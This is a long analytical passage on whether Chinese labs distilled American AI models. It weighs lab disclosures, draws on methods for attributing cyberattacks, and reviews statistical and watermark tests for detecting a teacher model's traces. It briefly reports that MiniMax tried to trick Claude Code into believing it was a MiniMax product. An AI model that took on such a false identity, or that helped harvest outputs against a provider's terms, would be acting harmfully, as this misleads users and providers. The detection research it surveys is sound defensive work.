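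DeepSeek is more open than many labs, but its disclosures still have large gaps. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored the company one or zero on a series of questions. DeepSeek got no points for disclosing how it acquires data, which public datasets it uses or whom it licenses data from. It got one point for naming its sources of synthetic data and another for explaining what that data is for.

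DeepSeek's original R1 paper mentions "thousands" of cold-start examples and several ways of getting them, including "directly prompting models" to write detailed answers, but that passage doesn't name all of the models. Stanford CRFM says the later version, published in Nature, clarifies how DeepSeek's own models, such as V3, were involved, but that DeepSeek hasn't fully explained how it acquired the data that turned V3 into R1.

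Labs keep quiet about most of their data, so such gaps don't show that a lab has distilled a rival's model. DeepSeek, for example, hasn't disclosed the name of its web crawler. Labs that do distil a rival's model have reasons to hide it: OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors, the US government has threatened sanctions, and an admission would, as Cheung notes, undermine China's claims of technological self-reliance. A reputation for original research also helps a lab attract staff and customers.

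Suppose that 95% of labs that distil a rival's model would leave this out of their reports, and that 80% of labs that don't distil would also say nothing on the subject. Someone who thought the chance of distillation was 50%, and then read a report that didn't mention it, should raise that estimate to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

Both percentages are invented. But as long as ordinary secrecy is common, silence will hardly change the odds.

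### What DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers

DeepSeek's researchers told the R1 paper's referees that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's own news story. Nature released documents from the peer review when it published the paper in September 2025.

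In the main text of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write only that they collected thousands of cold-start examples showing a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process", and they leave the details of the data to a supplement. In the supplement, which Stanford CRFM quotes, they say that they trained R1's base model entirely on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but acknowledge that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They add that they didn't intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, when developers often switch to higher-quality data.

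Two outside experts found the denial credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the paper's referees, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples. But Tunstall thought other labs' attempts to replicate the method showed it was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples.

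Sun's judgment is about whether to believe DeepSeek's denial. The company did not publish its training data with the paper, so readers have to take its word, though a false statement to a journal's referees would be a serious matter if it came out. Tunstall's argument is about what the lab could have achieved without OpenAI's reasoning, so it would hold even if DeepSeek had lied. That makes it more directly relevant to how much distillation contributed than the denial, which is only about whether distillation took place.

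The denial, as reported, also covers only reasoning examples and names only OpenAI. DeepSeek also trained R1 on other kinds of examples, such as writing and question answering, and took some of them from V3's post-training data. A rival's outputs could have reached R1 that way without making the statement about reasoning false. OpenAI's later claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs doesn't contradict the denial either, because the employees could have used those outputs for another model or for tests, or not used them at all. The denial dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover anything DeepSeek did with the answers it collected from Claude in July 2026.

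### Western labs that name their teachers

In July, China's Commerce Ministry said "it is understood" that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). By September this had become the more modest and more specific claim that some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, doesn't name the companies.

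At least one American lab, Thinking Machines, used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. It had pretrained the model, Inkling, independently. This account comes from *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that wants American labs to sell other Western companies the right to train on their models.

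The admission identifies the teacher and the stage of training, which is more than outsiders know about most alleged distillation by Chinese labs. But it provides very little evidence of how much Inkling gained. Kimi's examples may have saved Thinking Machines a few weeks of writing its own, with no effect on the finished model. Or they may have taught Inkling habits that made all the later training work better. To find out, the lab would have to start fine-tuning with different examples, repeat the rest of the training and compare the two models. If Moonshot had admitted to starting Kimi's fine-tuning with Claude's outputs, the same question would remain.

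Sequoia Capital treats the question of how much of Inkling came from Kimi as irrelevant to its argument, which is about legal access. Elsewhere in the essay, though, it claims that distillation closes the "costly final gap" between a strong base model and a nearly frontier one, and that it accounts for a meaningful share of Chinese models' advantage over American open models, even if its share of their total capability is smaller. This is plausible, since a teacher's examples are most useful in post-training. But the essay gives no figures for the claim, and Inkling's use of Kimi doesn't provide any either.

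The case also shows how the law affects what labs disclose. According to Sequoia, Thinking Machines could legally learn from Kimi, whereas equivalent use of GPT or Claude is prohibited. Labs risk little by admitting to the first kind of borrowing and have strong reason to hide the second. Counting admissions would therefore overstate American labs' use of rivals' outputs relative to Chinese labs' use. If Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's accusations suggest it might have, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi originally came from an American model.

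Much of the borrowing from China is direct use of open models, not distillation. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. These developers start from the trained model itself instead of training a model on its outputs. Sequoia reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, but this share measures reuse of weights, so it doesn't help estimate how much training on outputs adds.

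### Job notices and private accounts

Companies have to describe the skills they need, so job notices sometimes reveal plans that technical reports leave out. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, collected notices from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba for Epoch AI. They found, for example, that ByteDance was hiring some engineers to run its models on Nvidia chips and others with experience of Chinese alternatives. But they couldn't tell from the notices how far any lab had moved away from Nvidia, because that would require figures on how many chips of each kind it used.

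Notices about training data have the same weakness. An advertisement for someone to produce synthetic data shows that a lab plans to make some, but it would look the same whether the teacher was the lab's own model, an open one or Claude. Wu and colleagues report nothing about distillation and found no mention of foreign cloud computing, another way around American restrictions. A lab would have good reason to keep either subject out of a public advertisement, so their absence is weak evidence that it does neither.

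People at the labs sometimes say more in private. The writer of the blog Interconnected visited most of China's leading labs in 2026 and concluded that they distil mainly because they lack good data. China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay professionals to write and check training examples, and one team said it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. The writer expected independent labs such as Moonshot to depend on distillation most. Labs inside large companies, such as Alibaba's, could use data from the rest of the business, and Anthropic had not yet publicly accused any of them of distillation.

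Anthropic has since attributed far more exchanges with Claude to Alibaba than to any other lab. Perhaps Alibaba's own data was less useful for training than the author supposed. Or perhaps Alibaba queried Claude so heavily because the answers were cheap, in which case it may not be the lab that would lose the most without them.

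## Lessons from the attribution of cyberattacks

The accused labs disclose so little about their training data that outsiders mostly have to take the accusers' word for who sent the queries and what happened to the answers. Investigators of computer intrusions have faced a similar problem for decades. The intruder rarely confesses, the victim holds most of the evidence, and governments often have to respond before anyone is certain. The investigators' methods can be used to judge how well the evidence supports each part of a distillation claim.

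### How investigators attribute an intrusion

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reject the common view that investigators either solve an attribution or fail to. They describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels:

- **Technical:** how the intrusion worked. Investigators study the malicious code, the servers it contacted and the hours at which the intruders were active.
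- **Operational:** what kind of operation it was. Analysts combine the technical traces with other knowledge, such as the skills and preparation the attack required, and develop competing explanations.
- **Strategic:** who was responsible, and why.

Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. Log files may show how an intruder got in, but they seldom reveal a motive, so investigators need other kinds of sources to establish it. In 1998, American officials discovered that intruders had been taking files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Investigators supplemented the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old aerial images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this wider evidence let investigators attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

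*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) breaks each step of an attack into four linked elements: an adversary uses a capability, over some infrastructure, against a victim. An analyst who knows one element can use it to look for the others, for example by searching for other victims attacked through the same server. Each element gets its own confidence value, since an analyst may be sure which server an attack came through but have no idea who was using it.

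In a distillation campaign, the victim is the company that provides the model, the capability is the software that writes the prompts and collects the answers, and the infrastructure is the network of accounts and relays. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish infrastructure that the adversary owns from infrastructure that an intermediary controls. The victim usually sees only the second kind, which includes relays. According to the trade publication TechInformed, Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A provider can know such a network well and still be unsure which of the network's customers sent a particular request.

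### Likelihood and confidence

*Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence analysts, distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something happened. Confidence describes how good the basis for that judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who relies on a single informant may judge an event very likely but have low confidence in that judgment.

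The standards define likelihood terms as percentage ranges. "Roughly even chance" means 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also describe their sources' motives and possible biases, distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and assess plausible alternative explanations.

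British officials have followed a similar practice in public. The UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* puts the chance that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible at "95% +". According to an earlier government press release, *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the country's cybersecurity agency judged that the GRU was almost certainly behind a series of attacks, and the government then made its own judgment that the Kremlin was responsible.

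The American advisory on distillation is less careful. In their summary and their findings on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the NSA, CISA and FBI use "likely" only for the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns. They state as fact, without a confidence level, that the labs trained particular models on the outputs of American models. They also judge that distillation is the core of the labs' strategy without discussing other explanations for the scale of the querying. An advisory meant to help companies defend themselves may not have to meet the standards for intelligence reports, but its readers can't tell what the agencies observed directly and what they inferred.

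### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and reporters lost their wireless connection. Security researchers soon found clues in the malware that pointed to several different culprits.

Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, reviewed them. One part of the program wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as did earlier malware from Lazarus, a group usually linked to North Korea. About 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a group linked to China, and a function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in malware from APT10, another group linked to China. Other features resembled the 2017 malware NotPetya, which spread around the world.

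Most of these clues were weak because other attackers could easily have reproduced them. Researchers had already published descriptions of the Lazarus wiping method. The APT3 tool was built from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download.

A clue that looked much stronger was Olympic Destroyer's Rich header, which was identical to one in a Lazarus program. Microsoft's programming tools leave this record in the programs they produce, listing the tools used to build each one. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky, writing on its blog Securelist, compared the header with the rest of the file and found that someone had copied it from the Lazarus program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The researchers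 then found another version of the malware, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack, with a genuine header. They suspected that the attackers had been in a hurry and had forgotten to fake it.

Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* did not identify the culprit, but noted that the attackers' choice of hosting and privacy services matched the habits of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers and accused two of them of developing parts of both Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). No court has tested the charges. Computing's *UK accuses Russian GRU military intelligence of conducting malicious cyber campaigns* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency was also "highly confident" that the GRU had taken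 part, and that British officials said the hackers had posed as Chinese and North Korean.

If the prosecutors are right, the resemblance to NotPetya was a real clue and the resemblance to Lazarus was a plant. Nobody could have told them apart just by counting similarities. How much a trace should change an investigator's mind depends on how often other suspects would leave it too:

$$\frac{P(\text{Lazarus}\mid\text{trace})}{P(\text{others}\mid\text{trace})}=\frac{P(\text{trace}\mid\text{Lazarus})}{P(\text{trace}\mid\text{others})}\times\frac{P(\text{Lazarus})}{P(\text{others})}$$

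Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that Lazarus carried out an attack, and that Lazarus would leave a certain trace in 80% of its attacks. If only 1% of attacks by others would contain that trace, finding it raises the chance to 95%. If others would plant it in 40% of their attacks, the chance rises only to 33%. These invented percentages illustrate why a trace that is easy to copy deserves little weight, however exact the match.

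Framing is probably rare in distillation, because the labs want to hide and few others would gain from impersonating them. But clues can also mislead by accident. Customers of one relay may share a network address, and a model may call itself Claude because its developers trained it on web pages that contain Claude's answers. Developers can also easily stop a model from calling itself Claude. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. Answers that named MiniMax would have been more convenient for training, but they would also have helped if the lab wanted to pass Claude off to customers as its own model.

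### An attribution outsiders could check

In June 2014 the security company CrowdStrike published a report on a group it called Putter Panda. Rid and Buchanan use it to show how investigators can connect an intrusion to an organisation through one person. Nathaniel Hartley, a CrowdStrike researcher, had found someone using the name "cpyy" in a series of coordinated breaches. Registration records connected the name to Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's blogs and an online photo album. Pictures in a folder labelled "office" showed military hats, equipment and buildings, and Hartley used them to identify the location as the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army.

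Readers could follow the evidence from the name to the man and from the photographs to the building, and could object to any step they found weak. Rid and Buchanan found Hartley's evidence convincing, but report that staff at two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into individual hackers. Identifying a man's employer also doesn't prove that the employer ordered what he did.

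In its February accusations, Anthropic linked accounts to individual staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot in much the same way. But it published only its conclusions, so outsiders can't check whether a match is based on, say, a company email address or a coincidence of location and working hours.

### From an account to a released model

Accusers have to establish several links to connect a set of accounts to a finished model. The best-supported link is the one between the accounts and the company. Anthropic cites several kinds of evidence for it, and OpenAI has made a similar report about DeepSeek. Reports from two providers are harder to dismiss than a report from one, even though both providers compete with DeepSeek.

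The next step is to connect the people using the accounts to those who train the company's models. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish the operator, who carries out an intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. An employee's queries may have nothing to do with training, and a contractor might collect answers to sell to several labs. For most of the accused labs, the main evidence of data collection is the repetitive, coordinated prompting that Anthropic describes. The evidence is clearest for SenseTime, because Anthropic says it saw the company building the distillation pipeline.

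Whether a company is responsible for what an employee or contractor did is partly a legal question. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) similarly argues that naming the party ultimately responsible for a cyberattack raises legal, policy and political questions as well as factual ones.

The last link, between the collected data and a released model, has the least public support. Labs train many experimental models and throw away much of their data, so proof that a team collected Claude's answers doesn't show that it used them in a particular release. Anthropic makes this second claim about Qwen, and the NSA, CISA and FBI make it about Kimi K3 and about the earlier Kimi K2, which they say Moonshot trained on GPT-4o data. None of them has published the evidence.

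Outsiders can at least check some of the dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of teacher models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The original V3 and R1 were out by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating throughout 2025. If so, their dates for the campaign are wrong, and it isn't clear which data they think went into the original models.

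The table gives the likelihood of each link in ODNI's terms, assuming that the links it depends on hold. These likelihoods are rough judgments based only on public evidence.

| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts belonged to or worked for the company named | Very likely | Moderate | Outsiders can't inspect the records |
| Some of the users were collecting training data for that company | Very likely | Moderate | Providers describe the requests but publish few of them |
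| Some of the data went into a model the company released | Very likely | Low | This rests mostly on the effort the labs made to get the data |
| Fable 5's outputs went into Kimi K3 | Roughly even chance | Low | Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed the government's claim |

A conclusion that requires several uncertain claims to be true is less certain than any one of them. If each of the first three claims has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. On ODNI's scale, each claim is "very likely" given the ones before it, but all three together are only "likely".

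### Secrecy and commercial interest

Accusers have good reasons to withhold evidence. When Kaspersky published a report in 2014 on Careto, a Spanish-language spying operation, its operators shut it down within an hour. A lab that learned which detail had exposed its accounts would likewise change that detail. Talos notes that organisations with intercepted communications or human sources may be the least willing to share what they know.

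But secrecy makes their accusations less credible. Rid and Buchanan compare two American accusations. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, hinted in a speech that Iran was behind an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, and offered no evidence. In May 2014 prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers and described the victims, the stolen files and the timing of the thefts. They published little of the forensic evidence, less than the security company Mandiant had released about the same army unit 15 months earlier. Rid and Buchanan think even this limited detail strengthened the government's case. Anthropic's disclosures, which include dates and counts, resemble the indictment. Michael Kratsios's statement about Kimi K3 is more like Panetta's speech, except that Kratsios made the accusation outright.

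Security companies also have something to sell, but their rivals can often examine the same malware. Kaspersky could correct other companies' theories about Olympic Destroyer because it had the file, and it published identifying codes so that others could find the file and repeat the test. Anthropic's rivals can't catch a mistake in its analysis because they don't have its records of Claude's use, though they can usefully report what the same labs did on those rivals' platforms.

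Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and favours restrictions on chip exports to China. It used the February accusations to argue for those restrictions, according to the trade site SecurityBrief Asia. ODNI's standards require analysts to disclose this kind of motive in a source. Anthropic would gain little by blaming the wrong Chinese lab for a set of accounts and could be badly embarrassed if the mistake came out. It has more to gain from exaggerating how much the labs benefited, so its motives matter more when judging that claim. But its September report gave little support to the government's claim about Kimi K3, so it doesn't seem to endorse every accusation that would help its case. The accused labs have an equally strong interest in denying the accusations.

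Agreement between the government and the companies may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If the NSA, CISA and FBI relied on the companies' records, their advisory repeats that evidence instead of confirming it. Expectations can mislead investigators too. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume that Iran directed it. Similarly, officials who already believe that Chinese labs depend on distillation could read too much into a large number of queries.

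### Assessing the damage

Even perfect attribution would establish only that a lab had queried a rival's model and trained on the answers. Estimating how much the lab gained is closer to what investigators of cyberattacks call damage assessment, which they also find hard. Rid and Buchanan classify damage as direct or indirect, and as immediate or delayed. The attack on Saudi Aramco disabled 30,000 workstations at once, so the company could count them. The theft of intellectual property does indirect and delayed damage, because the victim suffers only if a competitor later makes good use of what was stolen. Rid and Buchanan consider this kind of damage the hardest to quantify.

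Nortel, a Canadian maker of networking equipment, collapsed after a long-running breach, and the case is controversial. Investigators could identify the hackers and every file they took without learning whether Nortel would have survived without the breach. Claims about how much distillation helped a follower lab have the same problem, because they depend on how good its model would have been without a rival's outputs.

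An attacker may also achieve less than it intended. Saudi Aramco's executives suspected that the attackers had tried and failed to sabotage oil production. Alibaba's heavy use of Claude may likewise show how much the company hoped to gain, but it could have gained less. Caltagirone and colleagues suggest recording the result of each event as success, failure or unknown. An analyst would record Alibaba's querying as a success if the company received the answers it wanted, even if those answers didn't improve Qwen.

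Saudi Aramco could inspect its own broken machines, but distillation doesn't change the provider's model. Any effect is in the student model, and the lab that trained it has the best evidence of what each set of data added. Outside researchers still have one advantage over anyone studying Nortel, because they can train small models with and without a teacher's outputs and compare the results.

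## Statistical tests for a teacher's traces in a model

A model trained on another model's answers picks up some of their wording, including stock phrases and punctuation. Researchers have developed tests that look for these traces in a finished model. Such a test could show that a rival model's outputs were in its training data, even if the lab says nothing and the rival model's provider keeps its records private.

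The obvious method, comparing the suspect's answers with those of several possible teachers and picking the closest match, is unreliable. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 19 small models on the outputs of three known teachers, then tried to identify each model's teacher. Counting shared phrases always identified Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and never identified OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Measuring how well the student predicted each candidate's text did even worse, because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict.

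A useful test therefore needs an estimate of how closely the suspect model would match a teacher if it had never trained on that teacher's outputs. The main tests get this baseline from different sources.

### Shadow models

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, get their baseline by training models of their own, called shadow models. They have in mind a provider that has logs of the questions a suspected lab sent to its model. The test has five steps:

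1. Collect a set of logged questions, with the teacher's reasoning for each.
2. Train two groups of shadow models from the same starting model. One group learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, while the other learns from reference answers and never sees the teacher's text.
3. Run every shadow model over the teacher's reasoning and record how well it predicts each token.
4. Do the same with the suspect, and work out for each question which group its score resembles more.
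5. Add up the results over all the questions and compare the suspect's total with those of the independently trained models.

In step 3, the score of a model $f$ on question $i$ is the average log-probability it gives to the $L_i$ tokens of the teacher's reasoning, $t_{i,1}$ to $t_{i,L_i}$:

$$g(f,i)=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L_i}\log p_f(t_{i,\ell})$$

Chen and Du fit a bell curve to each group's scores on that question. The suspect's evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two curves at its own score, and its total is the sum over all $N$ questions:

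$$\Lambda(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p\left(g(f,i)\mid\text{distilled}\right)}{p\left(g(f,i)\mid\text{independent}\right)}$$

The total is then converted into a p-value, an estimate of how often an independently trained model would score at least as high as the suspect. With $M$ independent shadow models,

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{independent models scoring at least as high}\}}{M+1}$$

In the experiment, the teacher was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspects and shadow models all started from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. With 500 questions and 50 shadow models in each group, the test flagged every distilled suspect and none of the independent ones at a significance level of 0.02. With 50 models, the level can't go much lower, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02.

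A score on one question ranked a distilled model above an independent one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding up scores from many questions works better because the noise partly cancels. If the errors on different questions were independent, using 500 questions would make the difference between the groups about 22 times larger relative to the noise, since $\sqrt{500}\approx 22$.

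The perfect score came under favourable conditions, though. Chen and Du knew the suspects' starting model and training procedure, and drew their test questions from the suspects' training data. A provider with good logs might be able to find such questions, but training 100 copies of a flagship model would be very expensive, and only the suspect lab knows its training procedure. Chen and Du also report no results for suspects distilled from a different teacher. A model trained on reasoning from its own lab's models might look more like the distilled group than like models trained on reference answers.

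### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues avoid most of that training by using an earlier checkpoint of the suspect, such as its base model, as the baseline. They run both models over each candidate teacher's answers and measure their loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. The score for candidate $k$ is the improvement from the earlier model $R$ to the suspect $S$:

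$$f_k=\text{loss}_R(k)-\text{loss}_S(k)$$

Suppose a suspect's loss is 0.9 on Claude's answers and 0.7 on GPT's. GPT looks like the better match. But if the earlier version's losses were 1.2 and 0.8, the suspect has improved by 0.3 on Claude's text and only 0.1 on GPT's, which points to Claude. (These numbers are invented.)

Rawat and colleagues identified the right teacher for all 19 of their students this way. They also identified DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher of seven public models known to have trained on its outputs, choosing from ten candidates. The signal appeared in one student after only 32 training examples.

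Picking the most likely teacher from a list of candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them was a teacher. To decide that, the researchers required a clear gap between the top two candidates on two separate sets of questions, with the same winner on both. This stricter test detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 taught by the two reasoning models but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning trace.

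To measure false positives, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test identified another model instead. It never did when they set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it identified a wrong teacher for five of the 19 when they used only other teachers' students. Anyone testing for traces of a new American model would therefore be wise to train a few students on it first and use them to set the threshold.

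The method needs the suspected model's token probabilities, which anyone can compute if its weights are public. It also needs the candidate teachers' full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, their success rate on the seven public models fell from 100% to zero. Outsiders rarely have the complete reasoning of Claude or GPT models, but Anthropic and OpenAI do, so they could run this test on the open models they suspect and publish the results.

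### The results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ

Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on models whose teachers are unknown. It ranked OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview near the top of the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1.

They then looked at unusual characters, such as typographic bullets, which o1 and its successor o3 use more often than other models do. The researchers prepared two copies of o1's outputs, one with these characters intact and one with each replaced by a code. A model that had learned from o1 should predict the intact copy better, relative to its earlier version. The difference in loss was between 0.06 and 0.07 in four students trained on o1's outputs, at most 0.04 in models that probably hadn't learned from o1, and 0.94 in R1.

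R1's gap is about 13 times larger than the gap in models trained on o1, which suggests that something else contributed to it. The baseline is the most likely cause, because the researchers compared R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older base model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.83 when the baseline was the 2019 model GPT-2 XL and 0.32 when it was GPT-OSS-20B, a close relative. In another check, replacing an instruction-tuned baseline with a base model cut the success rate for one teacher from 100% to zero.

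The R1 result is therefore weak evidence that text resembling o1's reached the model. It can't show whether DeepSeek collected that text from OpenAI or got it from web pages, which DeepSeek says contained some answers by OpenAI's models. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

The result for QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, is more convincing because its preview version from November 2024 is a much better baseline. DeepSeek-R1, which came out between the two, was clearly the best match. Alibaba may have trained QwQ-32B on the outputs of another Chinese lab's model.

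### Which questions a model trained on

A provider might instead want to know whether a suspect trained on particular questions from its logs. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, found that a distilled model answers questions from its training set with unusual certainty, giving many of its own tokens a probability close to 1. Their measure, token probability deviation, records how far the tokens fall short of that:

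$$S=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(0,\tau-p_i)^{\alpha}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th token in the model's answer and $E$ is the number of tokens with a probability below $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues used the first 300 tokens ($M=300$), with $\tau=1$ and $\alpha=0.6$. A token with a probability of 0.95 then contributes 0.17 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.6 contributes 0.58. A low score suggests that the question was in the training set.

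The researchers trained Qwen models of three sizes on three public sets of reasoning examples. The chance that a question from the training set scored lower than a new one ranged from 56% to 92%. In the best case, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of new questions caught 47% of the training questions. The test worked better when the model had trained on the examples more times, so a lab that uses each example once would probably leave a fainter trace.

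This test can't identify a teacher, because a lab could have asked its own model the same questions. It would be most useful to a provider whose logs contained odd questions that nobody else was likely to have written.

### Style

If a lab doesn't publish a model's weights or reveal its token probabilities, a tester can examine only the text the model produces. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) introduced a classifier for identifying a model's teacher from patterns in parts of speech rather than from the words themselves. Its accuracy was well above the 20% expected from guessing, but the researchers thought its practical value was unclear.

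*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a method called SCOUT. It labels each word in an answer by part of speech, then counts how often each run of three to five labels appears. For example, "Let me start", a typical phrase of Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, becomes verb, pronoun, verb. SCOUT averages these counts over many answers to build a profile of each candidate teacher, and discards the patterns that all candidates use about equally.

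Some profiles are close to almost everything, so SCOUT adjusts for that. If $D_k$ is the suspect's average distance from candidate $k$, the adjusted score is

$$Z_k=\frac{D_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the other candidates' average distance from $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest score is the best match, and SCOUT names no teacher if the runner-up is too close.

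Jang and colleagues tested this on 19 small models trained on mathematics and 19 trained on conversation. SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 in the first group and 15 in the second. When they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT never identified another model as the teacher. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the false positive rate were 15%, a test of 19 models would still produce no errors about 5% of the time.

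SCOUT has trouble telling a teacher from the teacher's other students. It identified R1 as the source of all seven models when the list contained ten candidates. When the researchers added six other models that had learned from R1 to the list, it picked R1 only once. So it could be hard to tell whether a lab queried Claude directly or trained on an open model that had learned from Claude.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

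A provider can make its outputs easier to trace by watermarking them. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" list of possible next tokens, and the provider makes its model slightly more likely to choose from that list. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student trained on watermarked text also becomes more likely to choose green tokens, though the effect is weaker.

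Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple test for it. If a proportion $\gamma$ of all tokens is green and the suspect chooses a green token in a proportion $g$ of $n$ test passages, a cautious p-value is

$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

If half of all tokens are green and the suspect model picks a green one 55% of the time over 1,000 passages, $p=e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. A stronger watermark is easier to find in the student but worsens the teacher's answers. Xu and colleagues reduced this loss of quality by favouring the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn from. At the same accuracy on school mathematics problems, their method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary scheme.

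Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta developed a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect's text (*Watermark Basins*, 2026). They calculate how training on the suspect's answers would change a small unwatermarked model. They repeat this with the teacher's answers, watermarked with the real key and with hundreds of decoy keys, and subtract the changes that ordinary models' text would also cause. If the suspect learned from the watermarked text, the remaining change from its answers should resemble the change from the real key's text more than the changes from the decoys'.

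In tests on 1,200 students of one teacher, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, this method identified 79% of the students with the easiest kind of watermark to detect and 45% with the hardest. The previous best method identified 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026. The watermark came too late to be used to test Kimi K3, which came out in July, or to trace the exchanges Anthropic reported for May to July. Even a clear trace of the watermark in a model would show only that the model had trained on Claude's text, which might have come from a public website.

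The table compares the five tests. The results aren't directly comparable, because each comes from different models and a different task.

| Test | What the tester needs | Correct detections | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models (Chen and Du) | Logged questions, the teacher's reasoning, the suspect's starting model and its predictions | All suspects | About 2% |
| Earlier version (Rawat and colleagues) | The suspect's probabilities, an earlier checkpoint, the teachers' reasoning | 13 of 19 students | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 for a new teacher |
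| Token probability deviation (Zhang and colleagues) | The suspect's probabilities and a list of questions | 47% of training questions, at best | 1% of other questions |
| Style (Jang and colleagues) | Text from the suspect and the candidate teachers | 18 of 19 and 15 of 19 students | 0 of 19 in both groups |
| Watermark (Chang and colleagues) | Text from the suspect, and a teacher that watermarks its outputs | 45–79% of students | 0.1% |

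### What a positive result means

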